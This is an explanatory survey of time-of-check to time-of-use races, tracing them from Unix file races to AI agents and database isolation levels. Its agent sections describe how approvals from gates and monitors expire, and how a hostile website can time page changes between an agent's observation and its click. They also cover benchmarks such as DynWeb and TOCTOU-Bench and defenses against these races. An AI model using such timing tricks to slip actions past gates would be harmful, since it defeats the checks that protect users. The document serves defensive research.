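# Time-of-check to time-of-use races when gating AI agents in shared, concurrent environments

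## What a gate checks, and how the state can change before the action

A time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race is a failure in which a program checks a condition, the condition stops holding, and the program acts as if it still held. Security engineers have known the problem since the 1970s, mainly from operating systems and their files. It has returned with AI agents, which are language models that pursue tasks by calling tools. These tools read or change things outside the model, such as files, database records, web pages and server settings. Developers often put a check before these calls and let an action run only if the check passes. When other agents, people or programs can change the same things, an action may be safe when checked but unsafe when it takes effect a few seconds later.

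*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop followed by agents that operate a web browser. The agent observes the page, chooses the next step based on that observation and its goal, applies the step to the live page, and observes the page again. It stops when it finishes the task or can make no further progress. An agent that restarts servers or sorts email follows the same loop with other tools. Each request to read or change something outside the model is one tool call. Between tool calls, the model receives no new information, so it works from what earlier calls returned.

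A per-action gate checks each action after an agent chooses it and before the tool call runs. It uses the proposed action and some picture of the current state to decide whether to allow the action, block it or ask a person. The gate may be a set of hand-written rules, a second language model or a human reviewer. In code it is often a hook, a function that the agent software runs just before each tool call. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes an adapter of this kind for LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents.

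*Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) defines the gate's verdict J_t on a pair (x_t, a_t), where a_t is the proposed action and x_t is the context, meaning the latest observation plus a short history. J_t is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) adds a true environment state s_t, hidden from the agent and the software that controls it, and a predicate P(u, s) that is true when action u is safe in state s. For the paper's infrastructure tasks, P requires that the operational precondition holds, that policy authorizes the action, that the data are intact and that the effect has not already happened. The gate computes its verdict from an observation, but safety depends on whether P holds at the commit, when the effect becomes durable and visible to others.

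A gate can let a bad action through because it misjudges the state, or because the state changes after it judges correctly. Shraga and colleagues isolate the second case by running the same deterministic checker, g, on the same action at two moments. An approval has expired if g(a_t, x_t) = 1 and g(a_t, x_{t+K}) = 0, where K is the number of steps between check and use. A more accurate gate misjudges the state less often, but its correct verdicts expire just as fast. If it is also slower, more of them will expire before the action runs.

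Only some changes invalidate an approval. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, an agent is about to promote a data snapshot that has passed validation. The promotion is still safe if an audit update changes the snapshot's record, but not if the snapshot later fails validation.

### The file race

*Race Conditions*, a page in FreeBSD's developer handbook, defines a race condition as anomalous behavior caused by an unexpected dependence on the timing of events. In *What are Race Conditions?*, Netzer and Miller (1992) found little agreement on exactly what counts as one, even among people studying parallel programs with shared memory. In a TOCTOU race, the events are a check, a change and a use, in that order.

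The textbook case comes from Unix, where some programs run with the powers of root, the administrator account, on behalf of ordinary users. Suppose such a program has to save data in a file that the user names. Root can write anywhere, so the program must first check whether the user has permission to write to that file. It makes a system call (a request to the core of the operating system) named `access`, which checks the user's own permissions. If the user may write to the file, the program calls `open`, which uses root's powers. Both calls work correctly, but they receive the same path name, and someone can make that name point to a different file between the two calls. `open` then succeeds on a file that `access` never checked, and the user can end up writing to the system's password file. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) treats this as the archetype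 and reports that several versions of the terminal program xterm had the flaw.

A path name is an unstable reference because the kernel, the core of the operating system, looks it up again on every call, following each directory in turn until it reaches a file. Anyone who can change one of those directories can change which file the path leads to. An operating system cannot simply forbid such changes, because people need to rename and replace files. *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification*, by Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues, describes the mapping from names to files as mutable by design.

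Unix also has a more stable kind of reference, the file descriptor. When a program opens a file, the kernel gives it a descriptor bound directly to the file, and no other process can redirect that descriptor. Bishop and Dilger derive a rule about pairs of calls from this. A race over the name is possible if both calls use the path name, but not if both use descriptors. If one call uses a name and the other a descriptor, the pair is safe only when the first call turned the name into the descriptor.

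The same paper describes two conditions that must both hold before anyone can exploit the flaw. The "programming condition" is that the code contains such an interval. The "environmental condition" is that an untrusted party can change something relevant during it. If only trusted users can write to the directories on the path, the `access` and `open` pair is harmless, so the same program can be safe on one machine and vulnerable on another. A small tool built for the study searched the source code of sendmail, a mail server, for the programming condition. It reported 24 candidate intervals, and manual inspection ruled out all but five. In one, sendmail read a file's permissions by name and later set permissions by name, so a user could change the permissions on someone else's file. The next base release fixed this with `fchmod`, a call that takes a descriptor.

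A file descriptor fixes which file a program uses, but the file's contents can still change. Bishop and Dilger note that either the binding between a name and an object or the object itself can change.

### From the 1970s to CWE-367

*Operating System Integrity in OS/VS2* (McPhee, 1974), an article about an IBM operating system, defines the problem in the form that later writers quote: between a validity check and the operation connected with it, there is a time interval in which someone can deliberately change the checked variables.

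Two research projects on operating-system security soon took up the problem. Abbott, Chin and colleagues (1976), in *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems*, sorted flaws into seven classes, including "asynchronous validation/inadequate serialization", which they described as the time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Their main example involves a memory address rather than a file name. A user's program asks the system to read data into an area of memory. The system validates the address, finds the device busy and queues the request, but the address stays in memory that the user can still write to. By the time the device is free, the address may point into the operating system. *Protection Analysis* (Bisbey and Hollingworth, 1978) reported on the other project, which according to Bishop and Dilger also listed the flaw as a kind of timing or synchronization error.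 Bishop and Dilger's own 1996 paper narrowed the subject to races over names, because a tool can search for those.

The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities, added the flaw in 2006. MITRE's *CWE-367* covers any product that checks a resource before using it when the resource can change in between "in a way that invalidates the results of the check". The entry falls under CWE-362, the general class for race conditions. In July 2026, *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition*, from the vulnerability database GCVE, listed 1,408 vulnerabilities under CWE-367. In a recent one, a login library looked up a single-use authorization code and deleted it in separate steps, so two simultaneous requests could both redeem the code. MITRE notes that such races are rarely reported outside the file system but are likely in code that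 attempts to be secure. That makes sense, since only a program that checks something can act on an outdated check, and checking is what a gate does.

### The classic remedies

The cleanest remedy is to carry out the check and the use as one indivisible (atomic) step, so that nothing can change in between. For files, FreeBSD advises a privileged program to take on the user's identity and call `open` directly. The kernel then tests the user's permissions as part of opening the file, so no separate check is needed. This is awkward in practice because the calls that switch identity behave differently on different Unix systems. Researchers have also proposed transactional file systems, in which a programmer marks the check and the use as one transaction, a group of reads and writes that the system treats as a unit. Tsafrir and colleagues found in a survey of the field that such file systems had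 not become common.

Another remedy is to hold a stable reference to the file by opening it once and doing everything afterwards through the descriptor. This prevents redirection, but inspecting the opened file may not be enough for every check. On Unix, the right to reach a file depends on every directory along the path, so a program that inspects only the opened file can conclude that a user was entitled to it when the permissions on one of those directories should have denied access.

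A program can also lock the resource. MITRE specifies that the program must take the lock before the check, so that the resource can't change between the check and its use. If the program takes the lock after the check, the resource may already have changed. The lock must also apply to everyone who can write to the resource.

Shortening the interval is a weaker measure. MITRE says it only makes an attack harder and does not fix the problem, and the history of the file race suggests that even this is optimistic. In 2004, Drew Dean and Alan Hu showed that no portable, deterministic technique makes `access` followed by `open` safe, so they proposed a probabilistic defense. Their routine repeated the check and the opening many times, so that an intruder would have to win every race. A year later, Nikita Borisov and colleagues defeated it with path names that took so much work to resolve that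 the program slowed down and they could win almost every race. An interval that is normally short does not stop an attacker who can lengthen it at will.

### What agents change

Research on TOCTOU races in AI agents is recent. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, put only two papers in its TOCTOU category, though other work from that summer treats the problem as stale verdicts or commit-time authorization. The earlier of the two, *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), locates the race between successive tool calls. The agent reads or validates something in one call and relies on it in the next.

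The most obvious difference is in the check-use gap, the time between reading or approving a state and the effect that depends on it. In the file race, the gap usually lasted milliseconds. An agent's gap includes the model's reasoning, which Jiang and colleagues put at seconds and sometimes longer, and any wait for a person to approve the action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* found that LangChain's approval feature shows the state when the model requests a write, accepts the approval later and then executes without rechecking or giving the model another turn in which it might notice a change. Shraga and colleagues measure an approval's age from the time of the observation, since an approval issued a millisecond ago may rest on a much older observation. If a system's controller acts every quarter of a second, the state can change eight times during two seconds of deliberation.

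An agent also composes a new sequence of calls for each prompt. Bishop and Dilger's tool could search sendmail for pairs of calls because they were in the source code. Lilienthal and Hong point out that these older defenses assume deterministic execution, fixed interfaces and a well-defined path through the program. With an agent, it can also be hard to tell which call was the check. Bishop and Dilger faced a mild form of this problem, since a Unix program may read a file's details either to authorize something or just to print a list. An agent may look at a calendar for no particular purpose or as the sole basis for a booking three calls later, and the difference lies in the model's reasoning.

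The check and the use are harder to make atomic on a web page or across several services than in a file system, where one kernel serves all users. A live web page runs its own scripts and timers, and Jiang and colleagues note that browsers offer an outside client no standard way to freeze the page while the client decides. Business tasks often spread the relevant facts over several services, with the permission in one, the record in another and the effect in a third. No single service can lock all of these, and the services share no equivalent of a file descriptor. Zheng and colleagues observe that a conditional update can test the row it modifies, but a check that depends on other rows or on external services needs coordination with whoever writes to those.

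Agents that act on web pages face almost the same problem of unstable names. Jiang and colleagues define Bind(a, s) as the concrete element or value that action a refers to in page state s. They define a vulnerability as a case where the state has changed between check time c and use time u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u). On the Forbes home page, an advertisement loaded after the agent had chosen where to click and covered part of the target, so the click could land on the advertisement. A value can also change while the element stays in place, as when a price refreshes without moving the purchase button and the agent confirms an order above the limit it had just verified. These two cases match Bishop and Dilger's two kinds of change, a new binding and an altered object.

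### Hostile changes and ordinary ones

McPhee described variables that someone changes deliberately, and Bishop and Dilger described an attacker who has to act within the interval between check and use. Hostile changes can also affect agents. In the threat model of Jiang and colleagues, the adversary controls a website that the agent visits and times small, plausible updates to fall between the agent's observation and its click. The page keeps working for human visitors. The attacker never touches the model, its prompt or its software, so there are no malicious instructions for a filter to detect.

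Nobody needs to be hostile, though. The Forbes advertisement was an ordinary advertisement. Shraga and colleagues exclude attackers from their model altogether and study systems that simply go on running while a verdict is on its way. In five simulated systems, among them a network of connected devices and a job dispatcher, between 3.4% and 24.7% of approvals that were right at the check were wrong eight simulator steps later. (A step stands for a different length of time in each system, so the range says little about seconds.)

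Race conditions can cause large outages even without AI. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes an outage of Amazon's cloud in Northern Virginia that lasted from late on October 19 to the following afternoon. InfoQ (2025) quotes the company's finding that the root cause was a "latent race condition" in the system that manages the database service's internet addresses. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*, two automated workers were applying plans for those addresses, and one ran slowly. While it was still working through an old plan, the other finished applying the newest plan and deleted the older ones. The slow worker, relying on a check that was now stale, put the old plan into effect. The other worker's cleanup then deleted that plan and every address in it.

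Both sorts of change break the assumption that the action will run on the same state that passed the check. If changes are rare and independent of the agent, halving the gap between check and action should roughly halve the number that fall inside it. But an attacker who can choose when to make the change, or lengthen the gap as Borisov and colleagues did, may succeed just as often. Where several agents share an environment, the change may well come from another agent, whose action passed its own gate a moment earlier.

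## How long the gap is in tool-calling and browser agents

In 2025 and 2026, researchers measured average gaps ranging from under two seconds for an agent calling tools in a chat workspace to about fifteen seconds for one tapping on a phone screen. The model's reasoning takes up most of that time. Several of these studies also tested lightweight defenses. Rewording the agent's instructions had little or no effect, but software that rechecked the state just before the action did much better, at least in small tests.

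### Gaps between tool calls

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* lists an August 2025 paper by Lilienthal and Hong as the first dedicated study of these races in agents. Lilienthal and Hong drew their tasks from AgentDojo, an existing test suite for agents that handle banking, Slack messages, travel bookings and office work. Each AgentDojo task pairs a written request with a sequence of tool calls that carries it out correctly. From 97 tasks, they dropped those that test malicious instructions and those that need only one call, since a race requires an agent to check something in one call and act on it in a later one. The remaining 66 tasks form TOCTOU-Bench.

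They then labelled each task by hand, counting it as vulnerable if an early call reads a resource, such as an inbox or a calendar, and a later call assumes it has not changed. Fifty-six of the 66 tasks, or 85%, were vulnerable. The label means only that a race is possible. Nobody changed the resources while the agent was working, so the study did not measure how often tasks actually go wrong. The tasks were also few, simulated, and chosen because they take at least two calls, so the share in real deployments could be quite different.

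Lilienthal and Hong tried a defense at each stage of the agent's work: the request, the plan and the tool call. They ran all three defenses with GPT-4o, a 2024 model much less capable than current models.

In prompt rewriting, a model reads the request and the list of available tools before the agent sees the request, and rewords anything that encourages the agent to check first and act later. For example, a request to check whether a file exists and then open it becomes a request to open the file only if it exists at the time of access. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53, and no safe task became vulnerable. The researchers attribute the small effect to the requests themselves, which were so explicit that the agent had little choice of tools. Rewording also can't help when the agent has no tool that checks for the file and opens it in one step, because the agent then has to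 do the two separately.

State integrity monitoring looks for risky sequences of tool calls. Before any task runs, GPT-4o classifies every ordered pair of tools, using only their descriptions. A pair is risky if the first tool could check data that the second uses. The monitor stores the risky pairs as a finite state automaton, a simple machine that recognizes certain patterns in a sequence. If the agent's next call would complete a risky pair, the monitor stops the call and alerts the user.

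The monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in AgentDojo's reference sequences, but only 14% in the sequences that the agent planned for itself. Its area under the curve was 0.62 and 0.57 respectively, only a little better than guessing, which scores 0.5 (perfect detection scores 1). A tool's description does not show whether the second call depends on the first in a particular task. Unlike the monitor, the people who labelled the tasks could see the request and the plan.

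Tool fusing replaces a risky pair of calls with a single tool that makes both back to back. In the Slack tasks, the average time between the two calls fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds, because the model no longer had a turn between them. But the model would have used that turn to interpret what the first call returned. In one example, logged in the paper's appendix, the user asks the agent to find the channel where Alice asked about a coffee mug and to reply there. The agent lists the channels, reads four of them, picks one and writes its reply. When the agent tries to send the reply, the monitor detects a risky pair and substitutes a tool that lists the channels again and then sends the message. The model has already chosen the channel and written the reply by then, and the log contains no comparison of the new list with the old one.

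The two calls inside the fused tool were 0.07 seconds apart, but the reply still depended on messages the agent had read before it began to write. A fused tool would protect the action if it checked the relevant condition itself and acted only if the condition held, as some database writes do.

Lilienthal and Hong report that, with all three defenses running, the share of executed trajectories containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. (A trajectory is the sequence of calls that the agent actually made.) This is hard to reconcile with the 56 vulnerable tasks out of 66, or with the 55 vulnerable plans, and the paper does not define the percentages or give their denominator. The percentages may count only the races that the monitor detected. The monitor's 14% detection rate, applied to 56 vulnerable tasks, gives about eight tasks, which is 12% of 66. If that is the explanation, the count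 fell from about eight tasks to five and left out most of the vulnerable trajectories. Without a definition of the percentages, the headline result does not show how many races remained.

### Agents that work through a screen

Agents that look at a screen and then click or tap tend to have longer gaps. Yi Qian, Kunwei Qian and colleagues (2026), whose study of Android agents is also titled *Mind the Gap*, timed five open-source agents from capturing the screen to acting. They ran three tasks ten times per agent. The average gap ranged from 4.18 seconds for AutoGLM to 15.43 seconds for Mobile-Agent-v3. In their simplest example of the danger, which involves no attacker, a phone call comes in while the agent is preparing to send a message, and the agent's tap answers the call.

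*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured an average of 6.51 seconds between a desktop agent's screenshot and its click or keystroke. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and performed ten tasks from OSWorld, a test suite of ordinary desktop work. For browser agents, Jiang and colleagues say one step of model reasoning typically takes 5 to 15 seconds.

| Setting | What the clock covers | Length of gap | Source |
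|---|---|---|---|
| Slack tools, GPT-4o | First call to second call in a risky pair | 1.70 s on average | Lilienthal and Hong |
| Desktop, Claude Opus 4.6 | Screenshot to input | 6.51 s on average, from 3.18 to 13.23 s | Xu |
| Five Android agents | Screen capture to action | Averages from 4.18 to 15.43 s | Qian and colleagues |
| Browser agents | One step of model reasoning | Typically 5 to 15 s | Jiang and colleagues |

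The studies used different models and tasks and started timing at different points, so the table gives a rough scale, not a ranking. The figures exclude the time a person might take to approve an action, and a second model that checks the action would add more time. Xu estimates that asking a language model to look at the screen again would take about five seconds, nearly as long as the gap itself. Qian and colleagues note that forced reasoning delays, which some agents use as a safety measure, also give the screen more time to change.

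### Layout, data and expiry

A long gap does harm only if something relevant changes during it. Under Jiang and colleagues' definition, the change must make the action refer to a different element or value, and a page can change in many ways in ten seconds without that happening.

They group the changes that matter into three types. A layout change adds, moves or covers elements, so a click may reach the wrong one. A data change alters a value the agent relied on, such as a price, but leaves the element in place. Expiry makes the next step invalid, as when a one-time password runs out, though the page may look the same. Expiry fits the formal definition loosely, since the agent still types the same code into the same box, but the server no longer accepts it.

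To test agents on these changes, Jiang and colleagues built DynWeb, which contains nine constructed pages and five cases on real websites. On three of the constructed pages, the layout changes: a pop-up covers a link, a carousel rotates, or a late-loading advertisement moves a product. On four, the data changes: a ticket price, a share price, the remaining stock of an item, or the current bid in an auction. On the last two, a password or a CAPTCHA expires. The tasks are simple, so that agents are unlikely to fail for unrelated reasons, and each has a fixed test of success. In the ticket task, for example, the agent must not buy above a stated price.

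The real cases use rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon, live prices on Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, and a Google Sheets document that several people are editing. None of them tests expiry.

The researchers ran ten popular open-source agents on all 14 cases. Every agent failed every data and expiry case. Seven also failed every layout case, while Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use passed them all. The race succeeded in 125 of the 140 combinations of agent and case.

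The three agents that withstood layout changes act on elements in the page's internal structure, the document object model (DOM). If a button moves, the action still goes to that button. If the button disappears, the action usually fails rather than reaching another element. The other agents click at screen coordinates, so whatever is there receives the click. Reading the page's structure does not help if the agent then clicks by position. Midscene works this way and failed every layout case.

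Like a file descriptor, a reference to a page element keeps pointing to the same object but does not guarantee that the conditions checked earlier still hold. An agent can press the correct purchase button after the price has risen, or submit a password through the correct field after the password has expired.

In these tests, the agents did not protect themselves against changes that arrived while they were deciding. The constructed pages changed on a fixed schedule, so the results do not show how often such changes arrive in ordinary browsing. Some of the real cases are also stricter than a user might be. In the two price cases, the agent has to report the current price of Apple shares or Bitcoin, and it fails if the page shows a different price by the time it answers. An agent that needs ten seconds will often fail in an active market, though the user may lose nothing. Jiang and colleagues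 scored only whether the race occurred and did not measure the harm that followed, since it would depend on what an attacker did next.

### Checking the page again before acting

Jiang and colleagues also tested a defense they call pre-execution validation. When the agent observes the page, the software starts two monitors built into the browser. One records elements that appear or disappear, along with changes to text and to attributes that affect what a control does, such as where a link leads or whether a button is disabled. It ignores cosmetic changes, such as a new background color. The other records changes in the size of visible elements, which can reveal a shift in layout even when the page's structure stays the same.

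Both monitors run while the model chooses its next action. Just before that action, a validator reads their records. If they contain any change, the validator cancels the action and tells the user that the page has changed. Otherwise, the action goes ahead.

The researchers added the validator to OpenAI's sample application for computer-using agents, which had failed all 14 cases. They ran each case ten times and counted the defense as failing if the race succeeded even once. The share of cases in which the race succeeded fell from 100% to 0% for all three types of change. The validator added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

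About 0.13 seconds still separated the final check from the action. The researchers first used a simplified model to work out an attacker's odds of hitting this gap. Suppose the agent's planning time is equally likely to fall anywhere between a and b seconds, and the gap lasts w seconds. If w is shorter than b − a, a single change falls inside the gap with a probability of at most w/(b − a). Planning times in their setup ranged over about five seconds, so the ceiling was 2.6%. They then tried two ways of timing the change, with 1,000 trials each, and the race succeeded in two trials with one method and three with the other.

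The low odds depend on the attacker being unable to predict when the model will finish. A faster model would shorten the main gap, but if its timing also became more regular, the remaining 0.13 seconds would be easier to hit. Qian and colleagues found that their phone agents' timing was fairly stable. One of the five averaged between 5.50 and 5.58 seconds on all three tasks.

The perfect score also does not measure the drawbacks of stopping. In every test case a relevant change occurred, so stopping was always the right response. On ordinary websites, advertisements and other small parts of the page refresh constantly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that such changes can cause benign blocks, in which the validator stops a safe action, but they do not report how often. Their measure also counts a cancelled action as a successful defense, even if the task remains unfinished. For example,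 cancelling the submission of an expired login code avoids an error, but the user is still not logged in.

Xu tested a similar check for agents that control a whole desktop. It compares a new screenshot with the earlier one, first around the intended click and then across the rest of the screen, and looks for suspicious new windows. The check takes less than a tenth of a second. With Claude Opus 4.6, it stopped the action in all 180 trials with a visible change and raised no false alarms in 30 trials without an attacker. But it stopped the action in only one of the 45 trials where a change inside a web page left the screen looking identical, and it did so because an unrelated animation was running.

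A second check helps only if it reads the part of the state that has changed. The browser monitors can detect a change in a page's structure that no screenshot would show, but they cannot detect a desktop notification that covers the browser.

### Why warnings do so little

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues tried a system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) that told the agent to be cautious about page updates. It made no measurable difference. The agent still chose its action from an earlier observation and applied it to a page that had since changed. A general warning contains no information about the change, and a model cannot react to something that happens after its last look at the page. If it looked again, the page could still change while it reasoned about the new observation.

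A specific notice that arrives after a change is more useful. In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) tested such notices in October with more recent models. They turned 40 question-answering tasks into folders of text files and altered a fact that each answer depended on. After the agent read the altered file, the software restored the original text. The agent's context (the text the model works from) still contained the altered version, but the agent had to give the answer that matched the restored file.

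| What the software did after the change | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 of 40 correct | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Sent a notice naming the changed file | 26 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Required the agent to view the old and new text | 36 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Refreshed the agent's context automatically | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

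The notice helped mainly when it led the agent to reread a file. GLM 5.2 answered correctly in 17 of the 18 tasks where it reread a file, but in only 6 of the other 22. Requiring the agent to view the old and new text worked better but took more steps and many more tokens. Claude Sonnet 5 used about 1.08 million tokens with this method, compared with about 0.5 million with automatic refreshing.

The automatic method, which Liu and colleagues call Concord, records which file each passage in the agent's context came from. If the file changes a little, Concord updates the passage. If it changes a lot, Concord removes the passage and makes the agent reread the file. The agent does not have to notice that its information is out of date.

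The experiment used local files, and the agents could only search, read and answer, so the worst outcome was a wrong answer. The prototype detected only changes made through one editing tool. Concord refreshes what an agent has read, but it does not revise the summaries, plans or decisions the agent has already drawn from that material. The same problem arises at a gate if the state changes after the agent has proposed an action, because updating the agent's context does not change the proposal.

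### The missing browser operation

The remaining 0.13-second gap in the browser experiment exists because checking the page and clicking on it are separate commands, and the page can change between them. The monitors also report through the browser's event loop, which handles events in turn, so a change may happen slightly before they record it.

Browser automation had this problem before language models. ChromeDriver lets scripts control Chrome, often to test websites. It finds an element's position and then clicks there. Chrome for Developers' *Clicking issues* gives movement of the element between those two steps as the most likely explanation for one common error, and advises developers to wait until the element stops moving or to retry the click. That may be enough for a website test, but an agent placing an order also needs to know that the price and stock have not changed.

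Jiang and colleagues suggest two operations that browsers could add. The first would briefly freeze part of a page while the agent acts. The browser would hold back changes to that part's structure and layout and prevent new elements from covering it, while the rest of the page kept working. The second is a conditional action. The agent would send a click together with the facts that must still hold, such as a button's identity and position, and the browser would check those facts and click in one atomic step. If a fact no longer held, the browser would return an error, and the agent could look at the page again and make a new plan.

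Chromium (2025), the open-source code on which Chrome is based, already has a more limited check for agents that act on web pages. Immediately before an agent clicks at a position on the screen, Chromium's *tool controller* looks up what the agent last observed there and which frame it belonged to. (A frame is a part of a page with its own document, such as an embedded advertisement.) If the click would now go to a frame that does not match, the browser ends the request and reports that the location has changed since the observation.

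This protects against some layout changes, but it is not the conditional action that Jiang and colleagues propose, because the check and the action are still separate steps. The code also needs an earlier observation to make the comparison, and a price can change within the same frame without affecting the result of the comparison. Chromium does send the element's last observed identity and position with the action, which is part of what a conditional click would need.

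Chrome for Developers (2026) describes WebMCP, which lets a website declare tools for tasks such as searching or checking out. An agent can then make one call with defined inputs instead of working through a series of buttons and fields. This removes the gaps between those clicks, but the agent may still read a price, spend several seconds deciding and then call the checkout tool. If the price changes in that time, whether the purchase goes through at the new price depends on what the site checks when it receives the call.

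## Database isolation levels and the errors each one allows

A site that offers a checkout tool usually keeps its prices and stock in a database. When a call arrives, the site's code reads the current price and stock, decides whether to accept the order, and writes the result. Other orders may be going through the same steps at that moment. A database can protect this sequence by running it as a single transaction.

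When a transaction commits, all its writes become durable and visible to other transactions. If it fails, the database rolls it back, which discards every change it made. The isolation level limits how much transactions running at the same time can interfere with one another.

Serializable transactions give the same result as running them one at a time in some order. This makes programming much simpler. *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (Ports and Grittner, 2012) explains that a transaction that does the right thing when it runs alone will also do so in any mix of serializable transactions. Weaker levels let more work proceed at once, but they allow errors that could not occur if the transactions ran one at a time.

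The 1992 SQL standard defined its isolation levels largely by which of three errors each one allows. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) showed that the definitions were ambiguous and omitted other errors, including the lost update and write skew. The standard's lowest level, read uncommitted, allows dirty reads, in which one transaction reads a change that another has not yet committed. If the other transaction then rolls back, the first has relied on data that was never committed. All the stronger levels prevent dirty reads.

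### Read committed

At read committed, the default isolation level in PostgreSQL, a transaction reads only committed data. According to the *Transaction Isolation* page of the PostgreSQL manual, each query reads the data committed before that query began. Two queries in the same transaction can therefore return different results.

In a non-repeatable read, a transaction reads a row again and finds that another transaction has changed or deleted it. In a phantom, it repeats a search and finds a different set of matching rows, perhaps because another transaction has added one. A transaction can also get a wrong result without reading anything twice. In one of Berenson and colleagues' examples, two accounts hold 50 each, and a transfer moves 40 from the first to the second. Another transaction reads the first account before the transfer and the second after it, so it finds a total of 140 instead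 of 100.

Read committed also allows lost updates. Suppose a counter stands at 10 and two transactions each try to add 1. Both read 10, both compute 11, and both write 11. The counter should be 12, but one of the additions has vanished. In the notation of Berenson and colleagues, where r, w and c stand for read, write and commit, and the number after each letter identifies the transaction, the sequence is:

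r1[x=10] r2[x=10] w2[x=11] c2 w1[x=11] c1

Both transactions read committed data, so the database met its guarantee. The error occurred because transaction 1 wrote a value based on an outdated read.

In PostgreSQL, a program can avoid a lost update by having the database do the addition. With the command "add 1 to the counter", the second transaction waits for the first to finish and then adds 1 to the new value. The update gets lost when the program reads the number, calculates the new value itself and writes it back. An agent that reads a stock count, reasons about it and writes a new count follows this pattern.

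PostgreSQL also rechecks an update's search condition if another transaction has changed the row. This works well for a condition on one known row but can fail when a command has to find its rows. In an example from the manual, a table has two rows with the values 9 and 10. One transaction adds 1 to both, while another tries to delete any row with the value 10. The delete skips the first row, which it still sees as 9, and waits for the second. When it can proceed, the second row is 11, so it deletes nothing, even though the table contained a 10 both before and after the update.

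### Repeatable read

Berenson and colleagues describe repeatable read in terms of locks. A transaction locks each row it reads and keeps the lock until it finishes, so other transactions can read the row but not change it.

This prevents non-repeatable reads and lost updates. In the counter example, each transaction would hold a read lock that blocks the other's write. Neither could continue until the database aborted one of them, and the aborted transaction could then restart and read the new value.

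Phantoms remain possible because a lock on existing rows does not cover rows added later. For example, if a set of tasks must not exceed eight hours in total, two transactions can each find seven hours of tasks and add a one-hour task, bringing the total to nine. Neither transaction changes a row that the other has read. To prevent this, the database has to lock the search condition, which covers any new row that would match it.

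### Snapshot isolation

Under snapshot isolation, a transaction sees all data committed by the time it started, plus its own writes. It does not see writes from transactions that commit later. Reads never wait for writes, which makes this level fast.

The database checks for conflicting writes when a transaction tries to commit. The transaction can commit only if no other has committed a change to the same data since it started. Berenson and colleagues call this rule "first-committer-wins". In the counter example, the second transaction to finish would abort, so no update would be lost.

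The rule compares only what transactions write, so it allows write skew. Suppose two accounts hold 60 each and must together hold at least 100. Two transactions each want to withdraw 20, one from each account. Both read a total of 120, calculate that 100 will remain, and go ahead. They write to different accounts, so both commit, leaving a total of 80. If they had run one after the other, the second would have found a total of 100 and refused the withdrawal.

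Even a transaction that only reads can get a misleading answer. In an example from Ports and Grittner, a system groups receipts into numbered batches. One transaction looks up the current batch number so that it can add a receipt. Before it finishes, another closes that batch and a third reports the batch's total. The first then adds its receipt to the closed batch, so the reported total is wrong. Without the report, the other two transactions would have been serializable.

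The table follows Berenson and colleagues' classification.

| Level | What a transaction reads | Dirty read | Lost update | Non-repeatable read | Phantom | Write skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read committed | Data committed by the time of each read | Prevented | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Repeatable read, using locks | Committed rows, which then stay locked | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Possible | Prevented |
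| Snapshot isolation | Data committed by the time it started | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Sometimes possible | Possible |
| Serializable | Data that fits some one-at-a-time order | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |

Phantoms are rated "sometimes possible" under snapshot isolation because a repeated search always returns the same rows, but two transactions can still break the eight-hour rule by each adding a task that is missing from the other's snapshot. Snapshot isolation is neither stronger nor weaker than repeatable read with locks, because each prevents an error that the other allows.

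### One name, different guarantees

A product's name for an isolation level does not always show which row of the table applies. PostgreSQL's "repeatable read" is snapshot isolation, as was its "serializable" before version 9.1. Ports and Grittner noted in 2012 that Oracle's "serializable" was still snapshot isolation. Some older products used "repeatable read" to mean full serializability. Warszawski and Bailis (2017), in *ACIDRain*, were surprised to find that MySQL's "repeatable read" allowed lost updates, so it behaved like read committed in their tests.

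Part of the confusion about isolation levels comes from defining them by how databases implement them. *Generalized Isolation Level Definitions* (Adya et al., 2000) proposes definitions that apply whether a database uses locks, keeps several versions of each row, or checks for conflicts only at the end of a transaction. But product settings still use the old names, so a developer who moves an agent's tools to another database can keep the same setting and get a weaker guarantee.

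### The precedence graph

One way to test whether an execution was serializable is to draw a precedence graph. Each transaction is a node, and an arrow from T1 to T2 means that T1 must come before T2 in any equivalent one-at-a-time order. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, list three reasons to draw such an arrow:

- T2 read a value that T1 wrote.
- T2 overwrote a value that T1 wrote.
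- T2 overwrote a value that T1 had read. This is an antidependency.

The execution is conflict-serializable if and only if the graph has no cycle. If there is no cycle, the transactions can be ordered so that every arrow points forward, which gives the equivalent serial order. A cycle makes this impossible because a transaction in it would have to come before itself. Conflict serializability is slightly stricter than serializability, since an execution whose graph has a cycle may still produce a valid result.

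In the write-skew example, T1 withdraws from account A and T2 withdraws from account B, but each reads both balances. T1 read B's balance before T2 changed it, so an arrow runs from T1 to T2. T2 read A's balance before T1 changed it, so another arrow runs from T2 to T1. Each transaction would have to come before the other, which no order allows.

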